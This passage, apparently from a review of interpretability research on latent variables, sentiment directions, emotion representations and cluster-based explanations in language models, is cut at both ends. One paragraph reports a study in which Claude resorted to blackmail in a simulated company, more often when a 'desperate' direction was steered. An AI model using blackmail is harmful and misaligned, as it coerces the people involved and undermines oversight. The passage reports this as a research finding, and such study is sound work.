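The theorem shows that learning meaningful variables without labels requires assumptions about both the model and the data. It doesn't show that such learning always fails, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that leads some models to the disentangled solution.

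Locatello and colleagues tested six existing training objectives by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets whose true factors were known. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. Settings that had worked best on one dataset by one measure beat or matched a random choice only 54.9% of the time on a different dataset and measure. These were simple images, so the percentages may not carry over to text, but the practical problem does. Someone who trains a sentence autoencoder once and names its variables has little reason to expect a second run to produce the same ones.

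ADVAE's assumptions come from its architecture and its data. The model has a small, fixed number of places, and attention lets each draw on a group of words. The training sentences mostly share one pattern, with varied words in each role. Felhi also relies on a result that VAEs with the usual independent encoder noise tend to align their variables with the directions in which the data vary most, much as principal component analysis does. He hypothesised that subjects, verbs and objects are such directions. This tendency resolves the rotation problem only if the factors differ in how much they vary. In the invented example, z₁ and z₂ vary equally, so the tendency wouldn't help.

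Although the models train without labels, some grammatical knowledge also entered through the choice of settings. For the comparison with QKVAE, Felhi used four latent variables because his earlier scores, which depended on the parser's labels, had generally been worse when there were more variables than roles.

Newer work makes its assumptions more explicit. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) treats a sentence as a combination of contents and roles, such as "animals" in the role of the one acting. It uses an invertible network to rearrange an autoencoder's latent space so that each combination of content and role has its own region. *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs* (2025) extends language autoencoders from grammar to rules of reasoning.

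*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning to predict the next token is enough for an ordinary language model to determine the latent concepts behind a text. One condition, which the paper describes as hard to verify in practice, is that the probabilities of the concepts given a token change only slowly from token to token. The proof covers only the last layer and leaves the intermediate layers as an open problem, so it gives no guarantee for concepts that researchers extract from those layers of a trained classifier.

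### Groups of texts that cut across the labels

The models so far rebuild sentences without assigning them a class. Ding and Gimpel (2019), in *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification*, put a latent variable into a classifier. Theirs is a generative classifier, which asks how probable the text would be under each label and picks the label that accounts for it best. The latent variable c has a small number of possible values, and the model is

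p(x, y, c) = p(x | c, y) p(c) p(y),

where y is the label. An LSTM predicts each word from the preceding words, the label and the value of c. To classify a text, the model sums over all values of c and chooses the label with the largest total.

Ding and Gimpel examined a model with ten values of c, trained on 4,000 news articles in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They assigned each article in a held-out set to its most probable value and read the resulting groups. One group had many future and progressive verbs, and another had many verbs in past and perfect tenses. Others featured place names, countries, dates, abbreviations, sums of money, or web links and symbols. They found no clear theme in two of the ten groups. They wrote the descriptions themselves and did not report whether other readers would agree.

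The four news categories were spread almost evenly within each group, so knowing an article's group barely helps to predict its category. This is true even of the "sums of money" group, which might be expected to contain mostly business articles. The design encourages this even spread because the model treats c and the label y as independent before it sees the text. The label already accounts for differences between categories, so c is most useful for describing differences within them.

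A variable like this can still affect individual decisions by changing how much a word counts as evidence. Suppose there are two equally likely labels, business and sport, and two equally likely values of c. If c means "full of figures", the word "million" has a probability of 0.010 under both labels. If c means "few figures", its probability is 0.004 for business and 0.001 for sport. The probability that a text consisting only of "million" is business is then 0.5 if c is "full of figures" and 0.8 if c is "few figures". Summing over both values of c gives 0.014/(0.014 + 0.011) = 0.56. Knowing that a text is full of figures is therefore a reason to discount the word "million", even though it favors neither label by itself.

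Ding and Gimpel's accuracy figures suggest that the variable helps when data are scarce. With 20 training articles per category, it raised accuracy from 37.8% to 61.4%, and a control with matching numbers of parameters gave the same result. With the full training set, the two models performed almost equally, at 90.1% and 90.0%. These figures are averages over many texts, so explaining one label would require comparing the predictions under different values of c, as in the example.

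They also tried a design in which the label can affect the words only through the latent variable c, so c has to carry everything the classifier uses to tell the labels apart. Adding a direct link from label to text improved accuracy on all six datasets at every training size reported. On the news articles, it added 27.9 points with 100 examples per category but only 0.4 with the full training set. On positive and negative Yelp reviews, it added between 3.4 and 8.6 points.

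Felhi tested whether a semi-supervised VAE, which learns from labelled and unlabelled texts together, needs a free latent variable when the only goal is to label texts. The model's encoder predicts the label, and a separate latent vector z describes everything else about the text. He removed z, the KL term, or both, and tested the results on two sentiment and two topic datasets with five amounts of labelled data. Only four of the 60 comparisons with the full model showed a significant difference at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce, and the simpler version did better in three of those. In this model z helps the decoder during training but isn't used to compute the label afterwards, so its contents could not be the reason for a decision, however readable they are.

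### Subtypes that enter the calculation

Zhang, Tu and Zhang (2019), in *Latent Variable Sentiment Grammar*, built a classifier that uses latent variables to compute sentiment labels. It works on a parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases and those into smaller phrases. Every phrase receives a sentiment label, and a grammar assigns a weight to each way the labels of two neighbouring phrases can combine into the label of the larger phrase. The latent variables split each label into subtypes, and each combination of subtypes has its own weight. A neural network adds weights for how well each subtype fits its phrase. To score a labelled tree, the classifier multiplies these weights together for each possible assignment of subtypes to the phrases, then sums the products.

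An invented sentence, "the plot drags, but the acting is superb", shows how this can matter. Suppose the first clause is negative and the second positive, and "negative" has a mild and a severe subtype. The network gives the first clause a weight of 3 for mild and 1 for severe. For a negative clause followed by a positive one, the grammar's weights for an overall positive label are 0.8 if the negative is mild and 0.1 if it is severe. For an overall negative label they are 0.2 and 0.9. With all other weights equal to one, the scores are

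positive: 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.5
negative: 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.5,

and the sentence comes out positive. If the network's weights were 1 and 3 instead, the scores would be 1.1 and 2.9 and the sentence would come out negative. The first clause is "negative" in both cases, and only its subtype accounts for the difference.

Zhang and colleagues tested one version with four subtypes per label and another that replaces the subtypes with points in a two-dimensional space. The table shows percentage accuracy on whole sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with either five labels or two. All four models use the same underlying network.

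| Model | Five labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a grammar | 51.5 | 89.4 |
| Grammar without subtypes | 51.7 | 89.7 |
| Grammar with four subtypes | 52.2 | 89.8 |
| Grammar with continuous subtypes | 52.9 | 89.8 |

The subtypes help more with five labels, where the classifier must separate strong opinions from weak ones. With only positive and negative labels, they raise the grammar's score by just 0.1 points. When the continuous version was added to a stronger network that used ELMo, the score rose from 54.6% to 56.0% on five labels and from 91.4% to 92.1% on two. All these results depend on parse trees from the dataset, which Zhang and colleagues supplied in both training and testing. A classifier for new reviews would have to produce its own trees, and errors in them would carry over into its predictions.

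Subtypes always enter the score under this formula, but they may not determine the label. The network also computes a weight for each possible label of the whole sentence directly from that sentence's hidden state, and a large enough weight could determine the label regardless of the subtypes of the smaller phrases. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often removing or changing a subtype changes the label.

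There is even less evidence for what the subtypes mean. Zhang and colleagues plotted strongly negative phrases of up to five words that the continuous version had classified correctly. Phrases about boredom clustered in one corner and phrases about stupidity mostly in the opposite corner, while general words such as "hate" and "bad" were scattered throughout. Zhang and colleagues did not show a similar plot for positive phrases, longer phrases or misclassified phrases.

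## Sentiment and emotion directions in transformer models

The transformer counterpart of the 2017 sentiment neuron is a sentiment direction, which combines many units. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found such a direction in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and Pythia, a family of open models.

Neither model is a sentiment classifier, so the researchers get a label by putting a prompt such as "Review Sentiment:" after the text and comparing the scores, called logits, that the model gives to "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token. The label is the sign of the logit difference, which is the "Positive" logit minus the "Negative" logit.

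### Five ways to find the direction

Tigges and colleagues started from a template. It states that a movie was "incredible" or "horrible", adds that the writer "enjoyed" or "hated" it, and leaves the model to complete a concluding sentence about the movie. They recorded the hidden state at the adjective for a few dozen adjectives and looked for a direction in five ways:

- The mean difference is the average hidden state of the positive adjectives minus that of the negative ones.
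- K-means sorts the hidden states into two clusters without using labels. The direction runs from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, also without labels.
- Logistic regression trains a probe to separate positive from negative adjectives and uses its weights as the direction.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) tries out directions by patching along them and adjusts the direction until patching changes the model's output as much as possible.

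In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction's similarity to any of them never exceeded 0.024. Tigges and colleagues concluded that all five are noisy versions of one direction. The lowest similarity, 0.73 between k-means and DAS, is far above chance but still corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees, so only about 53% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other.

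The researchers then scored ordinary web text on these directions. GPT-4 classified each sampled word as positive, negative or neutral in context. For words with the most extreme 0.1% of scores, the sign of the score matched GPT-4's classification 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the method. Words with middling scores were mostly neutral. The researchers gave GPT-4's classifications only a cursory check.

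The scores also depend on context. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", "fail" and "doubt" have negative scores in GPT-2's early layers and positive scores a few layers later, while "like" changes from positive to negative. Across 27 texts of this kind, the k-means score changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 96% of cases.

It is less clear that the direction represents one concept. Tigges and colleagues suspect it might split into more specific kinds of sentiment. They also found a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. Adding the sentiment direction to this one gives a "positive" direction, and subtracting it gives a "negative" one, so we could equally describe the model as having one scale from bad to good or separate scales for good and bad. The same choice arises between z₁, z₂ and their rotated versions u, v in a sentence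 autoencoder.

### Patching along one direction

Directional patching is a narrower form of patching that copies only the projection on one direction from one text to another. If d is the direction, scaled to length one, h the hidden state of the text under test and h\* that of a paired text with the opposite sentiment, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (h · d)d + (h\* · d)d.

Suppose the projection onto d is −3 for a negative review and +2 for a positive one. Patching adds 5d to the negative review's hidden state and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. Suppose also that the logit difference is 0.4 times the projection plus a contribution from the rest of the hidden state. If the rest contributes −0.5, the logit difference rises from −1.7 to +0.3 and the label flips. If the rest contributes −1.0, it rises from −2.2 to −0.2 and the label stays negative, although patching raised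 the logit difference by 2.0 in both cases.

Tigges and colleagues therefore report both the label-flip rate and the average shift in the logit difference. A shift of 100% means the logit difference changes sign and keeps its size, so a shift of 50% brings it to zero. In Pythia-1.4b, they tested the directions learned from the template, using template sentences with new adjectives and 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The table gives the results for each direction at its best layer, in per cent.

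| Direction | Template: labels flipped | Real phrases: labels flipped | Real phrases: average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0 | 53.5 | 47.0 |
| Logistic regression | 86.4 | 16.8 | 30.8 |
| Mean difference | 81.8 | 17.4 | 27.5 |
| K-means | 72.7 | 14.8 | 22.1 |
| PCA | 72.7 | 12.3 | 17.8 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

All five directions affect the model's output far more than a random direction does, so a direction learned from a few dozen adjectives has some effect on how the model processes real film criticism. But the four simpler methods flip only 12% to 17% of the labels on real phrases. DAS, the only method that uses the model's output to choose the direction, flips many more.

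That advantage is also a reason for caution. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit its training data or push hidden states outside their normal range. To see how this can mislead, suppose a hidden state has three entries (a, b, c), where a and c are both +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, b is always 0, and the logit difference is b + 0.5c. The logit difference doesn't depend on a, and b never varies, so neither explains the model's normal decisions. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a positive text into a negative one changes the hidden state from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), which raises the logit difference from −0.5 to +0.5. The label flips because the patch turns a difference in a, which doesn't affect the output, into a value of b that never normally occurs.

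Searching for more directions at once gives DAS more freedom, but it reduced the flip rate on real phrases to 49.0% with two directions and 39.4% with three. This pattern is consistent with overfitting to the template. The simpler methods are less prone to this problem because they don't use the model's output, but they may also capture the true direction less precisely.

Even on the template, the sentiment direction doesn't carry all the information GPT-2 uses. Tigges and colleagues identified nine attention heads that account for most of the model's behavior there. (An attention head is one of several parallel units in a layer that pass information between tokens.) Patching the heads' whole output at the adjective and verb flipped 97% of predictions, but patching only the part along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3%.

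For the tests on real phrases, the researchers kept only those that Pythia-1.4b classified correctly, which excluded 17%. The results therefore describe how the direction contributes to correct labels. The same direction may not be responsible when the model makes a mistake, such as misreading a sarcastic review.

### Sentiment stored at commas

*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, reports ablation results for a larger model, Pythia-2.8b. The researchers selected Treebank sentences that contain a comma and that the model classifies correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS direction from every token in every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. On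 2,000 full-length IMDB reviews, all of which the model had also classified correctly, removing the DAS direction reduced accuracy to 57%.

Removing the direction only at commas reduced accuracy on the Treebank sentences to 82%, a loss of 18 points, or 36% of the accuracy above chance. Replacing the entire hidden state at each comma with the average hidden state across commas instead reduced accuracy by 19 points. Almost all the information that commas contributed to this task therefore seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

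Tigges and colleagues attribute nearly half of the direction's effect to the commas, since 18 is 47% of 38. This assumes that the effects of different tokens can be added together. If the same information is available at other tokens, as with the redundant units in the sentiment neuron's network, the effect of removing the direction everywhere except at the commas might be larger or smaller than the remaining 20 points.

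A comma has no sentiment of its own, so any sentiment a model represents there must come from the preceding words. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif. The model collects the sentiment of a clause at a comma, a full stop or a noun, then uses it when processing later tokens. They tested the idea on short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and the model must predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous" about a gala.

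The researchers held the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't shift its attention to other tokens. They then replaced the value vectors, which attention averages, with those from a story with the preferences reversed. Replacing only the vectors for the words of the preference phrases changed the logit difference by 38%, replacing only those for the punctuation changed it by 37%, and replacing all of them changed it by 75%.

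Punctuation mattered more when the preference phrase was further away. In a version of the stories with full stops after the preference phrases, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15.

A model may collect a phrase's sentiment at a punctuation token, which complicates explanations that highlight the most influential words. For the review "The acting is superb, but the plot drags.", a tool that measures the influence of hidden states in a middle layer may highlight the comma. That could be faithful, since later layers may take the sentiment from there, but it would mean nothing to a reader. A tool that measures the influence of the input words would highlight "superb", which is more plausible and correctly identifies the source, but leaves out the step at the comma. Deleting the comma from the text doesn't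 show how much it mattered, because the model can then collect the sentiment at another token.

Explaining a highlighted comma requires tracing its score back to the clause before it, for example by patching the earlier words and measuring how the comma's score changes. Clause-by-clause scores might show that the first half of the review is favourable and the second unfavourable, which the final value of the sentiment neuron could not, but they would not show that the first half is about acting.

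The published study reports similar results for several other model families, including Gemma and Qwen. But *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found that changing the hidden state at the first full stop had a negligible effect in Gemma, while full stops carried important information in GPT-2's first four layers. How much a model relies on punctuation therefore needs checking for each model and task.

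### How much does a removal disturb the model?

Later work started from emotions such as joy and anger rather than sentiment labels. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, wrote roughly 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category. He averaged the hidden states within each category and took the first principal component of the nine averages. This component separated positive from negative film-review sentences with an AUC of 0.772 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. The AUC is the chance that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

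Removing this direction from every layer reduced accuracy by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points in three models. Removing random directions reduced it by an average of at most 0.88 points. Radwan measured accuracy with a separate logistic regression, trained on the unaltered hidden states, rather than with the model's own answers. Such a classifier can fail just because its inputs have shifted, as the invented classifier 0.9a + 0.1b − 0.2 did when a was set to zero. Adding the direction during text generation had no measurable effect on sentiment in the Qwen models, even though removing it had caused the 37.2-point drop in one of them.

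The random control also has a weakness. Radwan gave the random directions the same length as the emotion-based one, but a direction's length doesn't affect how much removing it changes the hidden state. Removing a direction w changes the hidden state h by |h · w|/‖w‖, which stays the same if w is doubled. This amount is the size of h's component along w, and it is usually very small for a random direction.

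In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tightened this control. They used 7,417 comments, each labelled with one emotion, to compute directions for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust in two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each emotion's direction is the average hidden state of its comments minus the mean of the other seven emotions' averages. The eight directions add up to zero, so any one can be computed from the other seven, and together they span at most seven dimensions.

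Khan and colleagues trained probes only on a text's eight emotion scores. On tweets, these probes distinguished positive from negative sentiment with 88.66% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger. Probes on random seven-dimensional spaces reached 53% and 54%, and probes on the full hidden state reached 91.70% and 93.46%. The emotion probes were less accurate on film-review sentences from SST-2, a two-label version of the Treebank, at 81.88% and 79.13%.

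However, the models may not use this information. On the same tweet test set, the smaller model's own answers were 85.88% correct, almost three points below the probe's accuracy. The probe and the model must disagree on at least that share of the tweets, so the probe cannot fully explain the model's answers.

Khan and colleagues tested the removals on 600 tweets, measuring accuracy by the models' own choice between "positive" and "negative". Removing the whole emotion space reduced accuracy by 9.33 and 9.67 points, while removing seven random directions reduced it by only 0.78 and 0.46 points. Both operations remove seven dimensions, but they do not disturb the hidden state equally.

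Khan and colleagues measured the disturbance as perturbation energy, the squared length of the change divided by the squared length of the original hidden state. A hidden state's squared length is split among n perpendicular directions, where n is its number of dimensions, so removing seven random directions takes out 7/n of it on average. This is 0.78% in the smaller model (n = 896) and 0.34% in the larger (n = 2,048). Hidden states tend to have larger components along directions computed from real texts, and removing the emotion space took out 4.66% and 8.10% of the squared length, about six and 23 times as much as random removal.

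They therefore repeated the experiment with a weaker removal,

h′ = h − βPh,

where Ph is the part of h inside the emotion space and β is a number between 0 and 1. The energy is proportional to β², so matching the average random removal takes a β of roughly √(0.77/4.66) = 0.41 in the smaller model and 0.21 in the larger. Khan and colleagues chose β separately for each tweet and averaged the results over 50 random spaces.

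| 600 tweets | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, nothing removed (%) | 87.17 | 87.50 |
| Accuracy, whole emotion space removed (%) | 77.83 | 77.83 |
| Energy of that removal (%) | 4.66 | 8.10 |
| Accuracy, random space removed (%) | 86.39 | 87.04 |
| Energy of that removal (%) | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy, emotion space partly removed, energy matched (%) | 84.00 | 85.94 |
| Extra loss compared with random removal (points) | 2.39 | 1.10 |

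When both removals take out equal energy, removing the emotion space lowers performance by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing a random space, or about 14 and 7 tweets out of 600. This matched experiment removed much less of the emotion space than the full removal did, so subtracting these figures from the nine-point drops does not show how much of the drops came from general disturbance. A control for the full removal would have to disturb the hidden state equally, which would take about 42 random directions in the smaller model and 166 in the larger.

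Small effects like these could also be due to chance. Khan and colleagues made eight comparisons, using two models, two datasets and two versions of the emotion directions. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 34% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold. The Holm correction adjusts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven, and so on. All four tweet results remained significant after the correction, but the larger model's two results only just passed, at 0.042 and 0.048. A stricter method gave the larger model's 1.10-point effect an interval from −0.25 to 2.31, which includes zero. The researchers also call the results exploratory because they had inspected these tweets in earlier analyses.

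On 600 SST-2 sentences, the extra losses were only 0.66 and 0.57 points, and no effect remained significant after the correction. This experiment therefore provides little evidence that these models used emotion scores to label film reviews. It isn't clear why the effect was weaker than on tweets, because the two samples differ in several ways.

### Emotion or just sentiment?

Even the effect on tweets may come from sentiment rather than from emotions as such. Khan and colleagues computed an ordinary sentiment direction, the average hidden state of positive texts minus that of negative ones, and measured how much of its squared length lies inside the emotion space. The emotion space covered 41% to 67%, depending on the model, the dataset and the version of the emotion directions. Random seven-dimensional spaces covered about 1% or less.

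Suppose a model uses only a general sentiment direction s, of length one, and no particular emotions such as joy or fear. Its logit difference is h · s, and a positive review has the hidden state 2s plus components orthogonal to both s and the emotion space. If the emotion space contains 60% of the squared length of s, removing that space reduces the logit difference from 2 to 0.8. Borderline reviews with other evidence against them would flip. A researcher who saw only the result of the removal could easily and wrongly conclude that the model had used emotions.

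The overlap is unsurprising because four of the eight emotions are pleasant and four are unpleasant. To isolate an effect specific to emotion, one could remove the sentiment direction from the emotion space, then test whether removing the rest still changes labels. One could also swap emotions that are both pleasant or both unpleasant. If replacing fear with anger changed a sentiment label while the sentiment score stayed fixed, general sentiment could not be the cause.

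Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of adding directions to the hidden states rather than removing them. They combined the eight emotions into one pleasant-minus-unpleasant direction and compared it with the ordinary sentiment direction. On tweets in the smaller model, the emotion-based direction changed the positive-minus-negative score by 0.393 at the highest strength, and the sentiment direction changed it by 0.398. The largest effect among 50 random directions was 0.187. The similar results for the first two suggest that the emotion-based direction works much like plain sentiment here.

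That result depended on removing the main component of neutral text from the emotion directions. Without this step, the directions produced an effect of only 0.112, less than that of the strongest random direction. At the layers the researchers chose, this component accounted for more than 99% of the variation among neutral texts in both models, so a direction with even a small share of it mostly reflects something other than emotion. The probes probably avoided the problem because they could combine the eight scores in a way that cancelled the component out, and removing it did not consistently help them.

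### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In a much larger study, *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic examined emotion directions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barenholtz (2026) describes their method in *World Properties without World Models*. They had Claude write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions and told it not to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. The direction for an emotion is the average hidden state over its stories minus the average over the other emotions' stories, with the main components of neutral dialogue removed. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), similar emotions have similar directions, and the main axes of the set roughly match valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is).

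Adding these directions changes what the model does. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a simulated company in which Claude could resort to blackmail. Claude did so in 22% of runs normally and in 72% when researchers strengthened the "desperate" direction and suppressed the "calm" one. Steering the opposite way reduced the rate to 0%.

This is stronger causal evidence than Khan and colleagues have for sentiment labels, but it concerns a different kind of behaviour. It also comes from experiments in which researchers set the activation themselves. Explaining an unmodified decision would require measuring how active the direction was and testing whether removing it would have changed the outcome.

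Barenholtz questions how much one can conclude from reading emotions out of hidden states. He repeated that part of Anthropic's analysis with static word vectors, which don't change with context, and represented each story by the average of its word vectors. Anthropic's stories were not available, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written under the same instructions. The averages separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. Banning the word "desperate" from a story doesn't remove the vocabulary of arrest, unemployment and abandonment that usually surrounds it.

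Some of the evidence for sentiment directions can withstand this objection. With averaged word vectors, a text's score on any direction is the average of its words' scores, so "don't" contributes the same score whether the next word is "doubt" or "like". In GPT-2, negation raised the score of "doubt" and lowered that of "like", which a fixed score for "don't" could not do. Barenholtz also notes that his baseline does not address steering or Anthropic's tests that change one quantity in a scenario while keeping the wording nearly the same.

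Goldenberg and Gross object to Anthropic's term "functional emotions" on different grounds. In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and they see no such changes in Claude. They think the directions are better described as representations of what emotion words mean. That weaker description would be enough to explain a sentiment label, provided the model used the representation to produce the label.

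Other directions affect the emotion a model expresses in its own writing. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted directions for six emotions from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by having it respond to the same neutral scenarios in different emotional tones. Adding a direction to ten of the model's layers produced text with the intended emotion 91% of the time. The model may use other information when it judges the emotion in someone else's text. Steering can also have side effects. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), emotion directions in Qwen also activated Chinese-language tokens.

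### The same direction can suggest different meanings

All these studies name a direction, usually based partly on the texts or words that score highest on it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how unreliable this evidence can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each collection with the highest values for a given unit.

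The sentences from the question site Quora that most strongly activated unit 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they showed characters taking objects such as documents and business cards out of pockets and bags. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have found a clear meaning for the unit and missed the other two.

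Two people then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-scoring sets for single units and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets drawn at random. A pattern in a direction's top-scoring sentences is therefore not evidence that the direction is special to the model. On average, each unit showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

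Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the highest-scoring sentences in each come from different regions. Second, sentences that lie close together tend to be about similar topics, so the few at the far end of any direction often share a theme. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there; the judges' rates of finding patterns ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

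Some directions kept a consistent relation to particular words. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a unit's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within one collection, this held for 23% to 30% of the unit–word pairs. It held across all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but almost none would have done so by chance.

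Tigges and colleagues found the sentiment direction with a template, then tested it on web text and film reviews and used it to change the model's output. This is stronger evidence than a list of top examples. The direction's exact orientation may still depend on the kind of text. In the smaller model that Khan and colleagues studied, the original emotion space covered 59% of the sentiment direction computed from tweets and 50% of the one computed from film reviews, so the two directions are not identical.

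## Explaining one prediction by a cluster of similar training examples

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) explains a prediction with a group of training examples rather than a score on a direction. Its method, Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT), looks for training texts whose hidden states resemble that of the new text. For a review labelled "positive", the explanation might be five training reviews that praise the actors, plus a sentence describing what they share.

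### Clusters as concepts

The clustering step comes from Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. They ran news sentences through BERT and collected the hidden states of about 210,000 words at each layer. Each hidden state started as its own cluster. The algorithm then repeatedly merged the two clusters whose merger least increased the total squared distance between the hidden states and their cluster averages, until 1,000 clusters remained.

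Hidden states depend on context, so one word can appear in several clusters. In BERT's last layer, decimal numbers used as percentages and those used as sums of money formed separate clusters. Three annotators examined 279 of the last layer's clusters and found 87.1% meaningful. One cluster grouped words such as "Moms" and "Aunt" with "Maid" and "Nanny", which Dalvi and colleagues regard as a sign of bias. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech.

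A readable theme in a cluster is weak evidence that the model uses that cluster, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' judges also found themes along random directions. Clusters differ from directions in that each hidden state belongs to exactly one cluster. The latent variable is the cluster's number, like the variable c in Ding and Gimpel's news classifier. But their classifier used c to compute the label, whereas LACOAT finds its clusters through a separate analysis of a model that has already been trained.

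### From a review to a cluster

LACOAT has four steps:

1. Cluster the hidden states of the training texts at each layer. For film reviews, Yu and colleagues formed 400 clusters per layer, using up to 20 occurrences of each word.
2. Find the tokens that contributed most to the prediction for the new review.
3. Assign the hidden states of those tokens to clusters, using a logistic regression trained on the cluster numbers from step 1.
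4. Show ChatGPT the review and examples from the cluster, and ask what they have in common.

They also clustered the hidden states of the classification token, a marker that BERT and similar models add to every text. The prediction head uses only this token's last hidden state, so that state has to represent the whole review.

Step 2 uses integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A gradient measures how fast the output F changes as one input number xᵢ changes. Gradients at the input itself can mislead. Suppose F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is not 0. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

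contribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they depend on the baseline. LACOAT uses a vector of zeros as the baseline and keeps the top tokens that make up half of the total attribution.

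In the last layer, this step always selects the classification token, because the head reads only that token and every other token's contribution is zero. The explanation is a cluster of whole reviews, which doesn't identify the words that mattered. Clusters from lower layers contain words but are less closely tied to the label. For one negative review, at the bottom layer of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the most influential word belonged to a cluster of comparative and superlative adjectives, both favourable and unfavourable. At layer 6, the cluster contained mostly negative adjectives and adverbs. Yu and colleagues found the last layer's clusters the most informative and used them for most of their evaluation.

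Step 3 also introduces errors. Yu and colleagues held back a tenth of the clustered hidden states and checked whether the logistic regression assigned them to the right cluster. In BERT's last layer, it did so for 68.24% of them, and the right cluster was among its top five predictions for 94.24%. They suggest that the clusters in this layer lie close together. Nearly a third of the time, then, the reader would see examples from the wrong cluster, though a neighbouring cluster may have a similar theme.

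### A negative review read as positive

In one of the paper's examples, BERT labelled a negative review "positive". The review's cluster contained mixed opinions. Some sampled reviews had favourable phrases such as "manages to charm", while another reviewer complained that a film "never quite lives up to its promise". ChatGPT reported no clear relation between them. Yu and colleagues argue that an expert can treat such a cluster as a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

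They then used a program that searches for small edits that change a prediction. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" changed the label to "negative". The edited review fell into a different cluster, which ChatGPT described as reviews expressing negative opinions and criticisms. (The paper's appendix describes the same edit as changing the label to "positive" and calls that the correct label, so the two accounts conflict.)

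The edit reveals more about the cause than either cluster does. It identifies a word that affected the label, and the appendix suggests that BERT may not have understood the phrase "laughing stock". The mixed cluster only shows that the final hidden state was in an unusual place. Mixed clusters do seem rare for whole reviews. In BERT's last layer, the most influential token of a training review, normally the classification token, was in a cluster dominated by the predicted class 99.25% of the time. Yu and colleagues did not report how often wrong predictions on new reviews coincide with mixed clusters, which would show how reliable a mixed cluster is as a warning.

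Clusters can also suggest why a model made an error. RoBERTa labelled a harmless comment containing religious and cultural terms as toxic. The comment's cluster contained many insults, and ChatGPT described religion and culture as the common theme. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate such topics with toxicity. They could test this by changing only the religious terms in the comment.

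### The written explanation helps less than the cluster

Four annotators judged LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions, 28 correct and 22 wrong. Yu and colleagues combined the annotators' judgments by majority for the yes-or-no questions and by averaging for the questions about whether something helped. The table gives the number of "yes" or "helps" answers after this step.

| Judgment | Correct predictions (28) | Wrong predictions (22) | All (50) |
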